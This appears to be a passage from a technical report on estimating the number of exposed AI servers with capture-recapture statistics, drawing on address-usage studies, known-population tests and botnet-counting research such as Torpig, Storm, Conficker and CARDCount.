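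Using more lists does not always improve the estimate. Flaxman and Vera (2007), in *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many connections each network on the Internet has. Several monitoring computers traced the routes that data took. Each monitor saw some of a network's connections, and the monitors' observations were highly dependent. The researchers made a two-list estimate from each pair of monitors and took the median. In their experiments this worked significantly better than the methods they tried for combining all the monitors at once, probably because of the complicated dependence between them. Even the pairwise method did not consistently reduce the error on one common type of simulated network.

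### Using recorded traits

Part of the dependence between lists comes from differences that an analyst can see. If cloud servers are easier to find than home computers, the analyst can estimate each group separately. In the example with 90 and 10 per cent capture probabilities, the two scans share 4,050 cloud servers and 50 home computers. The two-list formula gives 4,500 × 4,500 / 4,050 = 5,000 for the cloud and 500 × 500 / 50 = 5,000 for homes. The sum is the correct 10,000, while the combined data gave 6,098.

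Grouping servers by their traits becomes impractical when there are many traits. A hundred countries, five types of network and two groups of ports make 1,000 combinations, and many would have no server on both lists. An analyst can instead use a statistical model to predict how likely a server is to be on each list, given its traits. But errors in these predictions would carry over into the population estimate.

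Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, developed an estimator that reduces this problem. For servers with a given set of traits, let *q*₁ be the share of the found servers that are on list 1, *q*₂ the share on list 2 and *q*₁₂ the share on both. If the lists are independent among servers with the same traits, the share of all such servers that at least one list found is

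*g* = *q*₁₂ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂)

The two scans found 950 different home computers. Each list contains 52.6 per cent of them, and 5.26 per cent are on both, so *g* is 0.19 and the total is 950 / 0.19 = 5,000.

Now suppose the model predicts *q*₁₂ 20 per cent too high. The simple calculation then gives 4,167 home computers. The doubly robust estimator compares the predictions with the lists themselves, by giving each found server the value

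(1/*g*) × (*Y*₁/*q*₁ + *Y*₂/*q*₂ − *Y*₁*Y*₂/*q*₁₂)

and adding up these values. *Y*₁ is 1 if the server is on list 1 and 0 otherwise, and *Y*₂ is the same for list 2. If the predictions are right, the second bracket averages 1 and changes nothing. Here it averages 1.17, because fewer servers are on both lists than the model predicted. The estimate rises to 4,861, which reduces the error from 833 to 139. In general the remaining bias depends on products of two prediction errors, so it is small when each prediction is fairly accurate.

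Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for the predictions, and *drpop* (2021) provides software for the method. Country and network type would be convenient traits for AI servers, because an analyst can look them up for any address, whichever scanner found it. The network type is not always clear, but *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) extends the method to records with missing traits.

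The estimator still assumes that the lists are independent among servers with the same recorded traits. The model treats two home computers in the same country with the same Internet provider as identical, even if one is always on and the other is on for an hour a day. The second is harder for every scanner to find, so the estimate would still be too low.

### An estimate of used Internet addresses

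The closest precedent on the Internet is an estimate of IPv4 address use, made as the supply of unallocated addresses ran out. *Capturing Ghosts* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2014) combined scans, network traffic and server logs to estimate that 1.2 billion addresses were in use, about 45 per cent of those publicly routed. It also estimated that 6.3 million blocks of 256 addresses were in use, about 60 per cent of the publicly routed blocks.

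An earlier paper, *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (Zander, Andrew and colleagues, 2013), explains the approach and reports a lower estimate of 950 million to 1.09 billion. A later one, *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017), uses nine sources and updates the figures to the end of 2014 with data from Netflix.

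| Source | What it recorded | Addresses (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ping scans | Replies to a simple probe | 541.5 |
| Netflix | Viewers | 202.6 |
| A test of IPv6 readiness | Visitors to websites | 150.4 |
| Scans of port 80 | Replies from web servers | 124.2 |
| Swinburne University | Traffic through its router | 73.9 |
| Measurement Lab | People testing their connections | 27.0 |
| A spam blacklist | Suspected senders of spam | 19.2 |
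| Wikipedia | Edits by unregistered users | 8.8 |
| Steam, a gaming platform | Players | Confidential |

Together the sources contained 842 million different addresses, and the log-linear model gave an estimated total of 1,167 million. The researchers set the nine-way interaction to zero and dropped other terms that did not improve the fit enough to justify the complexity. With counts this large, even trivial differences look statistically significant, so a standard criterion would keep far too many terms. In 2013 the researchers therefore divided most counts by 1,000 before choosing a model. They called this a heuristic and treated their intervals only as a rough indication of how much the choice of model mattered.

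Most pairs of sources were positively correlated. The two kinds of scan were strongly correlated with each other and less so with the other sources, which is direct evidence that scans tend to find the same machines. Most of the lists of ordinary users also resembled one another. Zander and colleagues could compare scans with lists of viewers, players and Wikipedia editors, but Shodan, Censys, FOFA and LeakIX all find AI servers by probing or by indexing the results of probes.

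In 2013, as one of several checks on their estimates, the researchers took each of seven sources in turn and used the other six to predict how many of its addresses appeared nowhere else. The log-linear range contained the right answer for five sources and nearly did for Steam. It was too low for the ping scans, where almost half the addresses were in no other source. The two-list formula succeeded for only one source and was too low for the rest. The prediction therefore failed most clearly where one source reached many addresses that the others missed, which would also be the main concern with home AI servers.

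The 2017 paper compares the estimates with usage figures for seven networks. The estimates were up to ten times closer to these figures than the counts of observed addresses were. But for five of the networks, the figures were for peak simultaneous use, while the estimates covered a whole year. The largest network had only about 131,000 addresses, and at least five sources provided substantial data on each network.

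When the researchers left out one source at a time, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 110 million. The standard deviation fell to 45 million among the estimates that included the ping scans, so the result depended heavily on that source.

Zander and colleagues also fitted a latent class model, which divides addresses into hidden groups with different capture probabilities. It gave 1,239 million, only 6 per cent more than the log-linear model, and they took this as a sign that their result did not depend much on the choice of model. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used seven groups and nine lists can support only four. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues confirm that the earlier rule of at least two scans per group also applies to lists.

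The best support for the estimate is still the matching count that Richter and colleagues took from a content delivery network's logs, but their comparison with ping scans suggests it was slightly low. About 8 per cent of the addresses in their combined October data answered pings but never contacted the network. If that share applied to the whole year, about 1.3 billion addresses were in use.

The success does not carry over directly to AI servers. The researchers were counting addresses, so it did not matter if an address passed from one machine to another. Reassignment helped, because an address that several households used over 18 months had more chances to appear in a log. Reassignment also made the total much larger than the number of addresses in use at once. Zander and colleagues cite a study of one Internet provider in which 15 per cent of the addresses were in use at any given time,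 but 75 per cent were used at some point.

### Matching a server across lists

To count servers, an analyst has to decide whether entries on different lists refer to the same server. Missed matches raise a two-list estimate, as the earlier example of changed addresses showed, and false matches lower it.

Missed matches also affect estimates from three lists. Suppose list C in the earlier table recorded a new address for 5 per cent of the servers it shared with A or B. An analyst matching by address would then count 375 extra servers as only on C. The three-list estimate would rise from 19,750 to about 21,200, although the population had not changed.

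Such changes are common over long periods. Zander and colleagues pinged the whole IPv4 Internet several times, at least three or four months apart, and found only 60 to 70 per cent overlap between consecutive rounds. Changing addresses, lost packets and changes to networks all contributed to this. Lists from the same two days would have far fewer missed matches, but some home servers would still change address between the organisations' scans.

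False matches from reassigned addresses should be much rarer. If Ollama servers hold 20,000 of the 1.2 billion addresses in use, or one in 60,000, the next user of an address is unlikely to run Ollama too. False matches are more likely to come from several servers sharing one address. If Censys finds a server on port 8080 and Shodan finds another on port 11434 at the same address, matching by address alone counts them as one. Matching by address and port keeps them separate, but it counts one server as two if the operator has opened two ports to it.

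IPv6 needs a different matching rule because a single computer may use many addresses. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), a site typically receives a /64, a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses. Matching by block would correctly match a home server whose address changed within its block, but would count two servers in the same home as one. A server with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address could also appear on two lists with no address in common.

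Analysts could also match Ollama servers by the model lists in their replies. The example list that Hou and colleagues printed gives, to the nanosecond, the time each model was last modified. Two unrelated servers are very unlikely to share such a time. If two organisations saved these lists, an analyst could recognise a server after its address changed, as long as at least one model had stayed the same. Some matches could be false, since an operator who copies a whole machine might copy the times too, as might someone who builds a decoy from a real server's replies. But checking even a few thousand servers would show roughly how many matches had been missed by comparing addresses.

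The organisations may not want to share their lists, which are valuable to customers and useful to attackers. Zander and colleagues had the same problem with Netflix and solved it with encryption:

1. Each organisation encrypts its entries with its own secret key, shuffles them and passes them on.
2. Every other organisation adds its own encryption and shuffles the entries again.
3. The order of encryption does not affect the result, so an address that is on two lists ends up as the same code on both. Anyone with the final lists can count the matches without learning the addresses.

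Their software encrypted about 3,600 addresses a second on one processor core, so each round would take less than two minutes for a list of 300,000 Ollama servers. The method finds only exact matches, because a small difference between two entries produces completely different codes. The organisations would therefore have to agree in advance whether to encrypt the address, the address and port, or the time a model was last modified.

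## Tests on populations whose size was known

Nobody has a complete list of AI servers to check an estimate against, but researchers have tested the same formulas on rabbits in a pen, taxis in a city and mistakes in software documents, where they knew the true total. Most of the estimates were too low, and the size of the error depended heavily on how the researchers collected their samples.

### Rabbits in a pen

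In an experiment published in 1967, Edwards and Eberhardt put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a rabbit-proof enclosure, gave them four days to settle and then set traps on 18 consecutive nights. They made 142 captures of 76 different rabbits. Chao gives the capture frequencies:

| Times caught | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 43 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

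Two methods that assume every rabbit is equally likely to be caught gave estimates of 96 and 97, nearly 30 per cent too low. Chao's bound adds 43² / (2 × 16), or about 58 uncaught rabbits, for a total of 134. The correction for 18 nights lowers this to 131.

An error of one rabbit in 135 is partly luck, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 87 to 181. If three of the rabbits caught once had entered a trap a second time, the uncorrected estimate would have been 118.

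For the rabbits, the modified formula for one-inflation, which guards against false singletons by leaving out the members caught once, gives only 14 uncaught rabbits and a total of 90. That is still a valid minimum, but it is lower than the estimates that assume equal capture. The precaution was unnecessary here because marked rabbits don't come back with a new identity. For servers with changing addresses, an analyst may have to accept a similarly reduced estimate.

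Otis and colleagues ran the same data through their computer program. Its closure test gave a probability of 0.0165, which would normally suggest that rabbits had entered or left, but the pen was closed. They attributed the result to a fall in captures, from 86 in the first nine nights to 56 in the last nine. The program then selected model Mt, which ignores differences between rabbits, and estimated 76 rabbits, exactly the number caught, with a standard error near zero. This looks like a fault in the program, because solving the equation for model Mt gives about 96. An analyst who didn't know the true total might have thought the estimate was precise.

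### Taxis in Edinburgh

Carothers tested the method on Edinburgh's 420 taxis in a study published in 1973. Observers "captured" a taxi by recording it as it drove past. In scheme A they watched from a new set of points each day and varied the time of day, while in scheme B they kept to fixed stations. Otis and colleagues give the results for ten days of each:

| | Scheme A: new points daily | Scheme B: fixed stations |
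|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 500 | 475 |
| Different taxis seen | 283 | 241 |
| Taxis seen once | 142 | 104 |
| Taxis seen twice | 81 | 67 |
| Estimate assuming equal capture | 369 (12% too low) | 289 (31% too low) |
| Chao's bound, uncorrected | 407 (3% too low) | 322 (23% too low) |
| Jackknife estimate | 471 (12% too high) | 365 (13% too low) |

If all taxis had been equally easy to see, the observers would have seen about 302 different taxis in scheme A and 294 in scheme B. They saw fewer, especially in scheme B, because they kept seeing some of the same ones. A taxi that often drives past a fixed station appears day after day, while one that works elsewhere in the city may never appear.

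Because the total is known, the repeat sightings can also be used to measure how much the taxis differed in their chance of being seen. The standard deviation of the daily sighting probability was about 42 per cent of its mean in scheme A and 72 per cent in scheme B. By the earlier formula, *N* / (1 + *c*²), this variation would lower a typical two-day estimate to about 357 in scheme A and 277 in scheme B. Moving the observers around greatly reduced the differences between taxis but did not eliminate them. Repeated scans of one port from one network are more like scheme B.

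In scheme B, Otis and colleagues' test for differences in capture probability between taxis gave a p-value of 0.095, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. An analyst who therefore assumed that all taxis were equally likely to be captured would have underestimated the fleet by almost a third.

The jackknife estimate was too high in scheme A and too low in scheme B, although both schemes covered the same taxis. The 95 per cent interval for scheme A, 418 to 524, barely included the true number. The interval for scheme B, 325 to 406, excluded it.

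Chao compared the two estimators on 14 overlapping subsets of the taxi data, each with five sampling occasions. The jackknife estimates averaged 285, and only one of the 14 intervals contained the true number, 420. Chao's estimates averaged 399, and 12 of the intervals contained 420, or 13 with a logarithmic adjustment that moves the interval upwards. Chao's intervals contained 420 more often partly because some were very wide, including one that ran from 92 to 1,291.

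The observers in that subset saw 78 taxis once and only five twice, so the estimate was 691. Chao's estimate exceeded 420 in five of the 14 subsets. The formula gives a lower bound when applied to average counts, but an estimate from a small sample can be well above the true number by chance.

A method that works on one population may fail on another. Edwards and Eberhardt fitted a geometric series to the rabbit capture frequencies and estimated 136 rabbits with one version and 164 with another. When Carothers tried the same type of method on the taxis, it did little to reduce the error.

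### Defects in software documents

Software companies often ask several people to read a document separately and list its defects. Each person's reading corresponds to a scan, and a defect that appears on two lists is a recapture. The population is closed because everyone reads the same document.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight professionals inspected each of eight versions of documents describing what a program should do. Each version had 15 to 29 known defects, all real mistakes from the documents' development that the experimenters had put back in. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and applied six estimators to each team's lists of defects.

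The estimates were usually too low, and small teams did badly. The table gives the median error for three of the estimators.

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, with no differences | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, with differences between inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife, with differences between defects | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the jackknife was the worst of the three, because it needs more samples to benefit from its more realistic assumptions. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allowed for differences between defects had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Briand and colleagues considered an error above 20 per cent unacceptable, so they recommended the jackknife and at least four inspectors.

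Two of Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero but sometimes gave extreme results. The worst estimate from any team of three was 15 times the true number of defects. The lower-bound formula produces no estimate if no defect appears on exactly two lists, which happened for 13 per cent of teams with fewer than four inspectors. The jackknife failed for only 0.5 per cent of those teams.

Larger populations improved the estimates less than larger teams did. Documents with more defects produced fewer extreme estimates, but the median error changed little once there were at least 12 defects. The large number of AI servers should likewise prevent extreme estimates but not remove the bias.

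Allowing for differences between both inspectors and defects was not significantly better than allowing for differences between defects alone. But all the inspectors were experienced, and Briand and colleagues expected differences between inspectors to matter more in teams that included trainees. Scanners that use different ports and detection methods may also differ too much for this result to apply.

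Later work mostly supports the jackknife. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, used data from two new experiments to confirm an earlier study's conclusions. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little experience of using it in practice. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours estimators based on sample coverage, which needed the fewest inspectors to give accurate results.

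### Known errors and planted members

Scaling up the results might correct an estimator that is usually 30 per cent too low. Briand and colleagues tried this by measuring the median error on all but one of the documents and using it to correct the estimates for the remaining document.

The jackknife with two inspectors had a median error of −52 per cent, so correcting for it means multiplying every estimate by about 2.1. If a document has 20 defects, an estimate of 10 becomes 21, which is nearly right, but a correct estimate of 20 becomes 41. The correction brought the overall median error close to zero, but it left the estimates for some documents much too low and made others much too high. It also multiplied the variance by 3.7. A correction factor from Edinburgh's taxis would be even less suitable for AI servers, since the right factor differed between two surveys of the same taxis.

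Another way to measure what a search misses is to plant some members in the population. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972. If testers find 80 of 100 planted defects and 40 real ones, they have apparently found 80 per cent of the real defects, so there should be 50 in total. But if real defects are half as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 40 per cent of them, and there are 100. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find. A researcher who planted test servers in a well-connected data centre could have the same problem, because a scan would find them more easily than home computers.

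Documents with known defects may not represent ordinary ones. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) argued that the models needed testing on natural defects before companies used them. They took their data from two inspections of requirements documents written for a university course.

### More data and misleading intervals

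A 95 per cent interval should contain the true number in 95 per cent of repeated studies. Chao checked this by simulating populations of known size. The next table shows the results for 400 animals in five equal groups, with capture probabilities of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent.

| Sampling occasions | Average jackknife estimate | Jackknife intervals containing 400 | Average Chao estimate | Chao intervals containing 400 |
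|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 229 | 0% | 398 | 96% |
| 7 | 318 | 29% | 371 | 92% |
| 10 | 347 | 71% | 345 | 83% |

The Chao intervals include the logarithmic adjustment. The jackknife improved with more occasions, but Chao's estimate got worse. With five occasions, chance errors raised its average to almost 400. With ten, the estimate settled near the true lower bound of about 340, and the interval narrowed around that value, which was too low.

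This problem is more serious in larger populations. With 40,000 animals and the same capture probabilities, ten occasions would give an estimate of about 34,000 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 33,000 to 35,000. Almost no such interval would contain 40,000. With samples as large as those from Internet scans, it would be better to describe the result as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

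### Members with almost no chance of capture

The populations in these tests were easier to observe than AI servers. The rabbits shared a pen with the traps, taxis have to drive on public streets to find customers, and the defects were on pages that every inspector read. A taxi also keeps its number plate, while a server's address may change overnight.

Otis and colleagues expected the jackknife's error to be tolerable only with enough trapping occasions and very few animals that were practically impossible to trap. They treated an average capture probability below 0.10 as a warning sign. The average was about 0.06 for the rabbits and 0.11 to 0.12 for the taxis.

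For servers, a high average capture probability could hide a group that is rarely captured. In the earlier example, cloud servers had a capture probability of 90 per cent and home computers had one of 10 per cent, giving an average of 50 per cent. If the probability for home computers were only 1 per cent, the average would still be over 45 per cent.

The taxi data show how little such members can affect an estimate. Suppose Edinburgh had another 420 taxis, each with a 1 in 200 chance of passing an observer on a given day. In ten days of scheme A, the observers would on average see about 20 of them once and fewer than one twice. Chao's bound would rise from 407 to about 465 (95 per cent interval roughly 400 to 530), but the true number would be 840.

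## Counting infected computers in botnets

A botnet is a group of computers infected with the same malicious software, which lets a criminal control them all remotely. Researchers have struggled for about twenty years to count these computers, which they can usually recognise only by their addresses. Many of them, like many exposed AI servers, are home computers with changing addresses. In a few botnets, the software gave each machine an identifier, so researchers could measure how much the number of addresses differed from the number of machines.

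### Footprint and live population

Published botnet sizes often contradict one another, partly because "size" can mean different things, as Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) argue in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*. A botnet's footprint is the total number of machines infected over its lifetime, which shows how far the infection has spread. Its live population is the number of machines connected to its controller at the same moment, which shows how much damage the operator could do at once. For AI servers, SentinelLABS's count of 175,108 hosts is closer to a footprint, and Censys's one-day count is closer to a live population.

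Over 300 days, Abu Rajab and colleagues tracked 472 chat channels that operators used to send orders to their bots. The largest botnets had more than 450,000 members when counted by user name, but about 100,000 when counted by address. Usually only a few thousand of these were online at once. Across all the botnets, the researchers counted 1,153,371 names and 426,279 addresses. Neither total allows for machines that belonged to more than one botnet.

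User names were unreliable for counting bots because operators could multiply them. In 20 of the botnets, operators ordered the bots to open extra connections, or clones, under new names. These botnets had about 130,000 bots but produced 2,383,500 clones, or about 18 per bot, according to Abu Rajab and colleagues. Operators also moved bots temporarily from one botnet to another, so the same machine could count towards both.

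### The Torpig takeover

Torpig was a botnet that stole bank details and passwords. Its bots calculated web addresses from the date and looked for their controller there. Researchers in Santa Barbara worked out the calculation and registered some of the addresses before the criminals did, so for ten days in early 2009 the bots reported to the researchers' server (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011, *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*).

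Each bot made contact every 20 minutes and sent an identifier that the software derived from the machine's hard disk. The researchers saw 180,835 different identifiers. To check that each identifier belonged to one machine, they compared the other details sent with it, such as the operating system and language. In 2,079 cases the details conflicted, which suggested that several machines had the same identifier. Counting each combination of identifier and details separately gave 182,914 machines.

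Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, nearly seven for each machine. The error grew with the length of the count. The number of addresses differed from the number of machines by 1.3 per cent in an average hour, but exceeded it by 36.5 per cent over a day. The live population averaged about 48,500 machines, roughly a quarter of the ten-day footprint.

Address changes also distorted comparisons between countries, because some Internet providers reassign addresses much more often than others.

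| Country | Infected machines | Addresses | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54,627 | 158,209 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 46,508 | 383,077 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 24,413 | 325,816 | 13.3 |
| Netherlands | 2,331 | 4,073 | 1.7 |

The United States had the most infected machines but ranked third by number of IP addresses, far behind Italy and Germany. A few machines changed address very often. One used 694 addresses in ten days, and 706 machines used more than 100 each, which adds up to over 71,000 addresses.

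A steady flow of new addresses can also be mistaken for growth in the number of machines. The server recorded an average of 4,690 new addresses an hour but only 705 new machines, so about 85 per cent of the new addresses belonged to machines it had already recorded. SentinelLABS's data implied about 515 new AI hosts a day. If the same share applied there, only about 77 a day would be new servers, and daily turnover would be about 0.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The real figure is probably in between, since many AI servers run in the cloud and keep their addresses.

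Shared addresses caused an undercount. The researchers found 9,336 bots on private networks that shared just 2,753 addresses. An analyst with only the addresses could not have told how much of the overcount this offset.

### Impostors in the Storm botnet

A survey may count members that don't belong to the population. In *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008), Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues studied Storm, a botnet whose members passed messages to one another instead of to a central server. On a typical day, counting network identifiers would have given over 900,000 bots, and counting addresses would have given over 300,000. The researchers estimated that the true number was probably less than 40,000.

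One reason was that Storm used Overnet, a network that ordinary file-sharing programs also used. The researchers tried two rules for telling the bots from the file-sharers. The first classed members as bots if they didn't attach descriptions to what they published, because file-sharing programs did and most versions of Storm did not. This rule classed 94 per cent of members as bots, when the correct share was 35 per cent. The second classed members as bots if they made searches that only Storm was known to make, and it found a single bot.

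They knew the correct share because Storm's programmers had made a mistake. Overnet identifiers have 128 bits, but Storm's faulty random number generator could produce only 32,767 of them, so at least 96 per cent of the 900,000 identifiers could not have come from Storm bots.

Counting the valid identifiers did not give the number of machines either, because different bots could choose the same one. If 40,000 machines each picked one of the 32,767 possible identifiers at random, only about 23,100 of them would appear.

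In October 2007 Storm began encrypting its messages, which separated new bots from the file-sharers but not from impostors. Other research groups were running programs on the network to study it, and some people were filling it with false entries to disrupt it. The researchers' crawler, Stormdrain, therefore contacted each member about every 30 seconds and counted it as active only if it answered enough messages of different kinds. At one moment in February 2008, 38,630 of the 290,262 members it was tracking met this standard. Comparing these members' identifiers with the valid ones showed that nearly all were real bots.

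Impostors were a much smaller problem for Torpig, where the researchers removed 114 likely investigators from their total of 182,914. The difference between the two botnets suggests that an analyst can't apply one population's correction for impostors to another.

Censys used a limit of 45 services per host to remove decoys from its data on AI servers, but it had no list of valid identifiers to test that rule against. A similar check might be possible if real Ollama servers include some detail in their replies that decoys get wrong. Researchers would have to keep that detail secret, because decoy builders could copy it. The check on Storm also relied on impostors not knowing which identifiers were valid, and Kanich and colleagues assumed that they had not discovered the flaw.

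### Counting Conficker machines by their behaviour

Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), began infecting Windows machines in late 2008. By January 2009, security companies and news outlets were publishing estimates of 9 to 15 million infected machines. Weaver notes that such figures were often raw daily counts without a margin of error. In April, the security company Kaspersky Lab saw only 200,652 addresses in 24 hours on the network that the latest variant used for updates. The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009) reported that the botnet's effective size might be far smaller than people had thought.

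Weaver proposed a way to estimate the number of machines infected with the Conficker-C variant without identifying individual machines. Infected machines looked for one another by sending messages to random Internet addresses. Weaver had data from a large network that covered about 0.15 per cent of all IPv4 addresses, so on average it received that share of the random messages.

In a laboratory test, an infected machine settled down to about 2,400 messages an hour. The monitored network should therefore have received

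2,400 × 0.0015 = 3.6 messages an hour

from each active machine. If the messages follow a Poisson distribution, the chance that a machine sends none to the network in an hour is e^(−3.6), or 2.7 per cent. Even this small window on the Internet would detect about 97 per cent of the active machines.

This method takes the detection rate from a laboratory measurement, whereas capture-recapture infers it from the overlap between samples. It also depends less on addresses, because a thousand machines should produce about 3,600 messages an hour whether they have a thousand addresses or share one. The number of messages therefore gives an estimate of the number of machines.

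Real machines do not send messages at a constant rate. The laboratory machine started at five to ten times its eventual rate and slowed down over two hours, and users turn their computers off and restart them. Weaver's model therefore puts each machine in one of three states each hour: off, sending a burst of messages, or returning to its usual rate. The chance of moving between states depends on the time of day. Conficker-C was also an open population, but instead of using the Jolly-Seber method, Weaver planned to add two more states, one for the time before a machine's infection and one for the time after its removal.

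The weak point is the usual message rate per machine. If 360 messages arrive from one address in an hour, they could come from 100 machines sending 3.6 each or 50 sending 7.2 each. Weaver acknowledges that the data are little help in telling these cases apart when both the number of machines and their rates are uncertain. *Visualizing and Modeling the Scanning Behavior of the Conficker Botnet* (Weaver, 2015) later points out that controlled tests do not reflect how varied user behaviour is outside the laboratory.

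Weaver's 2010 proposal gives totals only for addresses. From 5 March to 24 April 2009, the network received Conficker-C messages from 33.6 million addresses. Kaspersky counted 200,652 addresses in one day. Even if it had seen that many new addresses every day, the total after 51 days would have been only 10.2 million. Kaspersky must have seen a smaller part of the botnet, or the botnet had shrunk by the day Kaspersky counted.

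The Internet research centre CAIDA checked its rule for recognising Conficker's messages by applying it to traffic from 21 November 2008, before the worm had appeared. About 0.005 per cent of the packets matched, and all of those matches must have been false. By 18 March 2009 the same rule matched 14 million packets an hour. A scanning organisation could test its Ollama signature the same way on archived scans from before Ollama existed.

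### Why addresses make poor marks

Weaver also explains why simple capture-recapture is unsuitable for botnets. Botnets are open populations with unequal capture probabilities, and researchers can observe only addresses, not machines. Counting addresses instead of machines doesn't help, because addresses have unequal capture probabilities even when all the machines are alike.

Weaver compares two addresses. A hundred infected machines share the first, while the second passes between a hundred machines, only one of which is infected. Suppose a survey has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each infected machine. The chance of detecting at least one machine behind the first address is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The survey finds the second address only if the infected machine has it at the time and the survey detects that machine. The chance of both is 0.05 per cent, so the survey is about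 2,000 times more likely to find the first address than the second.

A larger example shows the effect on an estimate. Suppose 1,000 infected machines share ten addresses, with 100 machines behind each, and another 1,000 each move around their own pool of 100 addresses.

| | Shared addresses | Changing addresses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Possible addresses | 10 | 100,000 | 100,010 |
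| Addresses in each survey | 9.9 | 50 | 59.9 |
| Addresses in both surveys | 9.9 | 0.03 | 9.9 |

The two-scan formula gives about 363, which matches neither the number of machines nor the number of addresses. More surveys of the same kind would not show which of the two the formula was meant to estimate.

### Converting addresses into machines

*How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) introduces CARDCount, which estimates the number of machines from the number of addresses and how long machines keep them.

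Suppose a machine keeps each address for *d* days and is online throughout an observation window of *T* days. It changes address *T*/*d* times on average. Including the address it had at the start, it uses

1 + *T*/*d* = (*d* + *T*)/*d*

addresses. If *A* is the number of addresses in the data, the number of machines is therefore

*A* × *d* / (*d* + *T*)

If a machine's address changes once a day, the machine uses an average of eight addresses rather than seven in a seven-day window, because the window rarely begins exactly when the address changes.

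When durations vary, the analyst multiplies *A* by the mean of *d* / (*d* + *T*). Averaging the durations first would give a different answer. If half of 1,000 addresses last one day and half last 60 days, the correct estimate for a seven-day window is 510 machines, but using the average duration of 30.5 days would give 813.

The calculation is separate for each network because Internet providers differ in how long their customers' addresses last. Two-thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses in the data lasted 24 hours, but Bell Canada's had no regular duration. The durations came from RIPE Atlas, a project with more than 10,000 small measuring devices in volunteers' homes and other networks. Each device has a permanent identifier and reports its public address every hour.

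Böck and colleagues tested CARDCount on the same devices, whose true number was known. They compared it with a plain count of addresses and with a method that adds up each network's peak number of simultaneously active addresses. They then repeated the test with a random 70 per cent of each hour's devices hidden. The table shows each estimate divided by the true number, so 1.00 means the estimate was exact.

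| | Plain count of addresses | Sum of network peaks | CARDCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, one day | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All data, four weeks | 5.12 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 70% hidden, one day | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 70% hidden, about a month | 4.96 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

With complete data, the network peaks gave slightly better estimates than CARDCount because the devices were nearly always on. CARDCount's estimates were far better when most of the data was hidden, because it needs only one sighting of each address. An address that lasts 24 hours has a 99.98 per cent chance of being seen at least once, even if the chance in any given hour is only 30 per cent.

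The test favoured CARDCount in one respect because the address durations came from the same devices it was counting. When the researchers added 24 hours to each duration or subtracted 12, the estimates moved outside the original 95 per cent intervals. Those intervals also do not account for machines that come and go, and in the tests with hidden data the true number sometimes fell outside them.

### Hajime and Mirai

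Böck and colleagues then applied the method to Hajime and Mirai, two botnets that infected routers, cameras and similar devices. They had enough information on address durations for only 1.5 per cent of Hajime's addresses and 3.9 per cent of Mirai's, so the estimates cover a few dozen networks in each botnet.

| | One day (average) | Seven days (average) | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime, count of addresses | 4,592 | 11,290 | 33,496 |
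| Hajime, CARDCount | 4,108 | 5,930 | 7,269 |
| Hajime, sum of network peaks | 3,096 | 3,351 | 3,521 |
| Mirai, count of addresses | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Mirai, CARDCount | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |
| Mirai, sum of network peaks | 1,837 | 2,187 | 2,673 |

The paper reports that over 28 days CARDCount was 51.6 per cent more accurate than the best earlier method for Hajime and 69.1 per cent more accurate for Mirai. But nobody knew the true size of either botnet, so these percentages show only how far the earlier estimates fell below CARDCount's. The evidence that CARDCount is accurate comes from the RIPE Atlas test.

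CARDCount's estimates also rise as the window gets longer, by a factor of 1.8 for Hajime and 2.9 for Mirai. In a stable population they should stay about the same. Infections came and went during the month, and most Mirai infections lasted only a few hours, so the 28-day estimate doesn't measure how many devices were infected at one time or how many were infected over the whole month. Böck and colleagues suggest treating CARDCount's estimate as a lower bound. If it is one, the number of Hajime infections over 28 days was probably between 7,269 and 33,496, ignoring the effect of shared addresses.

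The true number could have been even higher, because bots can share an address. About 9.5 per cent of all Hajime addresses showed signs of two or more bots at the same time, and these addresses were spread over two-thirds of the networks. CARDCount does not correct for this.

### A thousand addresses over 293 days

SentinelLABS's study of AI servers covered 293 days, ten times as long as the longest window for Hajime and Mirai. The same formula can show how many servers might be behind 1,000 addresses in such a study. The first three rows of the table assume that each server was always online and that the scans found every address it used.

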